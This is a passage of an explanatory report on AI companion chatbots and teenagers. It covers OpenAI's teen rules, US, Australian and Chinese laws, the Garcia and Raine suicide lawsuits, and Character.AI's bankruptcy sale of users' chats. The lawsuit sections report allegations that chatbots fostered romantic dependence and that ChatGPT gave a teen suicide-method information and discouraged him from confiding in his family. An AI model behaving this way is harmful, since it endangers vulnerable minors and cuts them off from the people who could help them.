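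The August 2026 version deals more directly with attachment. ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the model shouldn't use terms of endearment, and Jonas told reporters that it shouldn't call itself a friend. It also shouldn't describe physical gestures as if it had a body. OpenAI's head of child development, Allison Mishkin, said her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model.

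This remedy is more precise than a ban because a teenager can still ask a chatbot for advice after a break-up, without being called "sweetheart". In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, adolescents felt less close to the plainer chatbot, which suggests that the remedy could work.

Participants in Yu and colleagues' study suggested further changes that only a developer could make. One was a neutral "lobby" character that would check on a teenager after an intense conversation. Another was to let a character leave a scene gracefully instead of refusing to continue. In one participant's example, Percy Jackson, the hero of a children's book series, would button his shirt and leave the bedroom. Nobody has tested whether such changes reduce harm, but a developer could compare them within weeks by giving different versions to different users, with proper consent and safeguards.

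A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI says its principles describe what it intends, and outside testers found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as one. Training a model to avoid the word "friend" is much easier than training it not to act like one, especially when the user wants a friend.

OpenAI has begun publishing test results for under-18s alongside its models. It lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content as test areas, but not emotional dependence. If OpenAI published how often ChatGPT breaks the company's rules on romance and dependence, families could judge how much they still needed to do to protect their children.

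## How laws and courts divide the duty between parents and developers

Lawmakers can rely on parents to protect adolescents, by requiring parental consent, or on developers, by regulating the chatbots. Many legislatures are trying both. Where no statute defines developers' duties, courts decide them, but the best-known suits over chatbots have so far produced settlements and early rulings rather than verdicts.

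### What the laws require

| Measure | Who must act | Main requirement | If they don't | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Companion operators | A crisis procedure, plus break reminders for known minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force from January 2026 |
| Texas's SCOPE Act | Online services | Tools for parents, and their permission before selling a minor's data | The state can sue | In force from September 2024 |
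| GUARD Act (US Senate bill) | Chatbot companies | Check every user's age and refuse companions to minors | Fines of up to $100,000 | Introduced October 2025 |
| Australia's online safety codes | Chatbot providers, among others | Check age before allowing sexual or self-harm material | Penalties of up to A$49.5 million | In force from March 2026 |
| Texas's app-store law | App stores | Get a parent's approval for each app a minor downloads | The state can sue | Blocked by a judge in December 2025 |

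None of these measures creates new legal liability for parents. Those that require a parent's permission give parents more to do, but they make the company responsible for asking.

#### Duties on the product

SB 243 regulates the companion itself. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal messages that includes referring the user to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to do something sexually explicit.

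That wording seems to allow a text-only romance that gives the teenager no instructions. The law also doesn't stop a companion from claiming to be lonely, and its extra duties don't apply to a 14-year-old whom the operator believes to be 19.

It is also unclear how the break reminders apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT, which showed testers no reminders in three hours of heavy use across several chats. Whether that would violate the California law depends on two questions: does ChatGPT count as a companion chatbot, and do several chats in a row count as one continuing interaction?

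California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. AB 1064 would have kept minors from using any companion that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

#### Parents' consent and tools

According to the Texas Attorney General, the state's SCOPE Act requires companies to give parents tools to manage the privacy settings on their child's account. It also forbids companies to share or sell a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission. The attorney general's office has used the law to investigate Character.AI and 14 other companies.

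In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that went further. Under the draft, a company would need a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. Guardians could receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters, and limit time and spending. These controls resemble the ones American companies offer, but a minor couldn't use the service until a guardian had agreed.

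Most families never turn on optional controls, and requiring parental consent solves that problem. But parents would consent before the relationship existed, when they knew least about it. A mother who approves a storytelling app in September has no reason to check it again in January, when her son is telling it that he hates himself. Requiring consent also doesn't protect adolescents who turn to a chatbot because the parent who consents is mistreating them.

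#### Age limits

As introduced, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and make companies verify every user's age. It would protect adolescents whose parents do nothing, but it would also overrule parents who would allow some companion use and require adults to prove their age.

Australia has instead restricted what companions can do with minors. Its codes require age checks before a chatbot can produce sexual or self-harm material, but don't bar minors from chatbots altogether. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s covers services where users interact with each other, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its user. The British government announced its own under-16 social media ban in June 2026. Such bans cover companions only if lawmakers define the banned services broadly enough, and a narrow definition could push some adolescents from Snapchat to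 a chatbot.

#### Approval through app stores

Texas's app-store law would have made Apple and Google determine the age of every account holder and get a parent's approval each time a minor downloaded an app. Federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. He compared the law to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door and ask a parent before a teenager could come in or buy a book.

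The law was broad enough to cover weather apps as well as Character.AI. A law limited to companion apps might survive a court challenge more easily, but it would not cover chatbots that open in a browser.

#### The dispute in Congress

Federal lawmakers disagree about whether developers should have a general duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a package of child safety bills by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care that senators call essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, which cover addictive design and chatbots.

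The lack of a duty of care matters because a list of banned features goes out of date. If a law forbids an AI companion to say "I love you", a developer can comply and still let it say "nobody understands you like I do". The duty would cover both, but companies would know less in advance about what they were allowed to build.

Other bills regulate the product and also give parents a role. One from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Senators Curtis and Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a framework for safety, privacy and "parental empowerment".

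In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to comply with and wouldn't protect children. She prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls over age verification and blanket bans. The worry about a patchwork is reasonable, particularly for small companies. But a law that relied mainly on parental controls would do little for the many families who don't use them.

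### What courts have decided

Only a verdict or a judge's decision after hearing the evidence establishes what a company did. Journalists often treat lawsuits and settlements as equally good evidence.

| Case | What it has produced | Findings of fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | An early ruling, then a settlement | No |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Allegations and a denial | No |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Allegations filed in October 2026 | No |
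| First Los Angeles social media trial | A verdict against Meta and YouTube | Yes |
| New Mexico v. Meta | A verdict and a court order | Yes |
| Other states' claims against Meta | A settlement in August 2026 | No |

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out her allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage, in its 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

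Garcia alleged that Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for 12-year-olds, and was addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His parents noticed that he was spending more time alone and had left the basketball team, and they took him to a therapist. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and thought social media was the problem. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone, intending to keep it until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character and died.

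If this account is accurate, his parents did much of what experts recommend. They saw the warning signs, got professional help and restricted access. But they could not address the companion relationship, because neither they nor the therapist understood its part in his distress.

The companies' main defences, none of which concerned the family, were that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what a chatbot writes, that Character.AI is a service and not a product, and that the companies owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him.

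Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025:

- **Speech:** she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.
- **Product:** she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Claims about the ideas a character expressed did not qualify.
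- **Duty:** she held that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk, and that the companies were in a position to control it.

The third ruling is the most important for parents. Garcia's lawyers conceded that Character.AI never had the kind of custody over Sewell that a hospital has over a patient. Conway instead based the duty on control over the product, which a developer always has, no matter how closely parents supervise.

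Conway also allowed a claim that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers. Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known about them. The claim therefore depends on whether a warned parent would act. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Garcia would have seen a warning, since her son was the one using the app. His question suggests that a useful warning would have to reach parents directly.

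Goldman thinks the ruling was badly wrong. He argues that strings of words are obviously speech, and that design can't be separated from expression because nobody can describe what is wrong with an app without describing what it says. The second argument is hard to answer when a companion professes love, because that is both a design choice and a message, but it is much weaker when the complaint is a missing age check. Goldman also argued that the government could not constitutionally require age checks, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

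No higher court will rule on these questions in Garcia's case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI also settled several similar suits. A settlement isn't an admission of liability, and Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges, although they may find it persuasive.

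#### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that it later gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product, that he had been suicidal for years before using it, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. It also pointed to its terms of use, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

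The argument about consent would make parents responsible for a requirement they may not have known about. A teenager could accept the terms alone, and OpenAI had no system for asking a parent. The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts is stronger, because the Raines have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the death. But a company that knows suicidal teenagers may confide in its chatbot has more reason to prepare for them.

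By December 2026 the San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. In one, a Lebanese father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). If so, a filter for explicit content might not have blocked those discussions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

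Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and many of their accusations resemble those that states had made against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

#### The social media trials

The first trial in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at about six and Instagram at about nine. She said their design had addicted her and damaged her mental health. Meta's lawyers blamed other causes, including her difficult family life.

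Her lawyers used Project MYST, an unpublished Meta survey, to argue that the company knew parental supervision made little difference. The survey was too weak to prove that, but it was awkward for Meta, which recommends parental supervision as a safeguard.

In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. That left no share for the plaintiff's family, although the jurors may not have been asked to assign it one.

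One verdict can't settle thousands of other cases, and a family that had ignored clear warnings for years might get a different result. In August, lawyers were still arguing over whether to combine the second and third trials, which Meta's lawyer called "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury also found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. That August, the court ordered Meta to change how it protects teenagers, including from its chatbots. Such an order can help every teenager who uses the service, whereas damages go to those who sue.

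Families suing over chatbots may have an advantage over those suing social media companies. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. An AI companion's messages come from the developer's own software, so that protection is harder to apply to them.

### What happened when Character.AI failed

A developer can owe a duty and be unable to meet it. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, the law automatically paused most private lawsuits against it. People with unpaid claims for injury usually have to share what is left after lenders with security and the costs of the bankruptcy. Suppose that $20 million is left to cover $200 million in claims. A family owed $1 million would receive:

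$1 million × (20 ÷ 200) = $100,000

Character.AI's most sensitive asset was its users' conversations. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company held chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. The company also held locations and internal risk scores for users it had flagged.

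Under American bankruptcy law, a company that has promised not to pass on personal information can sell it only after an independent ombudsman has examined the sale and the court has approved it. The court in this case ordered such a review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale and asked the judge to at least exclude children's conversations.

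The first contract with the bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, shows how easily a developer's promises can lapse. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's assurances in the contract about consent, age checks and minors expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after the sale. The contract also depended on a court order freeing the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations.

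The terms later improved. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive any under-18s' accounts or data. Adults' chats would move with the platform so that adults could keep using it. The sale still needs court approval, and hearings are due on 7 and 8 December.

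Excluding under-18s' accounts may still leave in chats that users wrote as minors. Someone who was 17 when Character.AI closed its open-ended chats in November 2025 is now 18, so their account may count as an adult's even if they wrote every message in it as a child. If the company's users aged 13 to 17 were evenly spread by age, about a fifth of them would have turned 18 in the past year. The exclusion may also miss teenagers who registered as adults. The attorneys general asked for a better test, based on whether the user was a minor when they wrote the chat.

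One argument for letting adults' chats move is that deleting them would end relationships some users depend on, much as Replika's sudden change did. The court could protect privacy without this loss by letting users choose whether their chats move and deleting the chats of those who don't reply.

The bankruptcy also shows an advantage of laws over promises. Whoever runs Character.AI in California must comply with SB 243, but the company's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s was voluntary. Parents who relied on that ban now have to trust a different company, Smirks and Pangs, which has said it will maintain Character.AI's safety standards.

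### Whether parental controls work as a legal defence

No case described here has tested whether a chatbot developer can escape liability by offering parental controls. Garcia settled before trial, and her son died a year before Character.AI introduced its weekly email to parents. Adam Raine died five months before OpenAI launched its parental controls.

A lack of parental controls can become part of a legal case against a company. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleges that it "lacks parental controls and adequate content filtering" and exposed minors to harmful chats without their parents' knowledge. Character.AI was already sending parents its weekly email by then, but the email only reported how long a teenager had spent in the app and gave parents no controls.

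When a company adds controls after a death, American courts generally don't let juries treat this as proof that the company had been negligent, because companies might otherwise put off safety improvements. But California's version of this rule doesn't cover claims that a product was defective, so plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases may be able to use OpenAI's later changes as evidence for those claims.

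Product liability law gives a developer little reason to rely on parental controls alone. Under a widely used American standard, a warning doesn't excuse a dangerous design if the maker could reasonably have removed the danger. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to these controls. If one design change would stop a companion from begging a teenager to stay, the developer probably can't defend itself by showing that parents could have set quiet hours. That defence should be stronger for harms the developer can't remove by changing the design, such as a teenager staying up too late with an otherwise harmless story.

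The Los Angeles verdict gives only limited guidance. Meta had offered supervision tools for Instagram since 2022 and still lost, but K.G.M. had started using the app years before those tools existed. A better test would be a case in which a teenager was harmed while working controls went unused.

In such a case, parental controls might reduce what the company pays without clearing it of liability. Many American states let a jury reduce a parent's compensation in proportion to the parent's own fault. A company could argue that a mother who ignored three alerts was partly to blame, but that argument would be much harder to make about a parent who never knew the controls existed.
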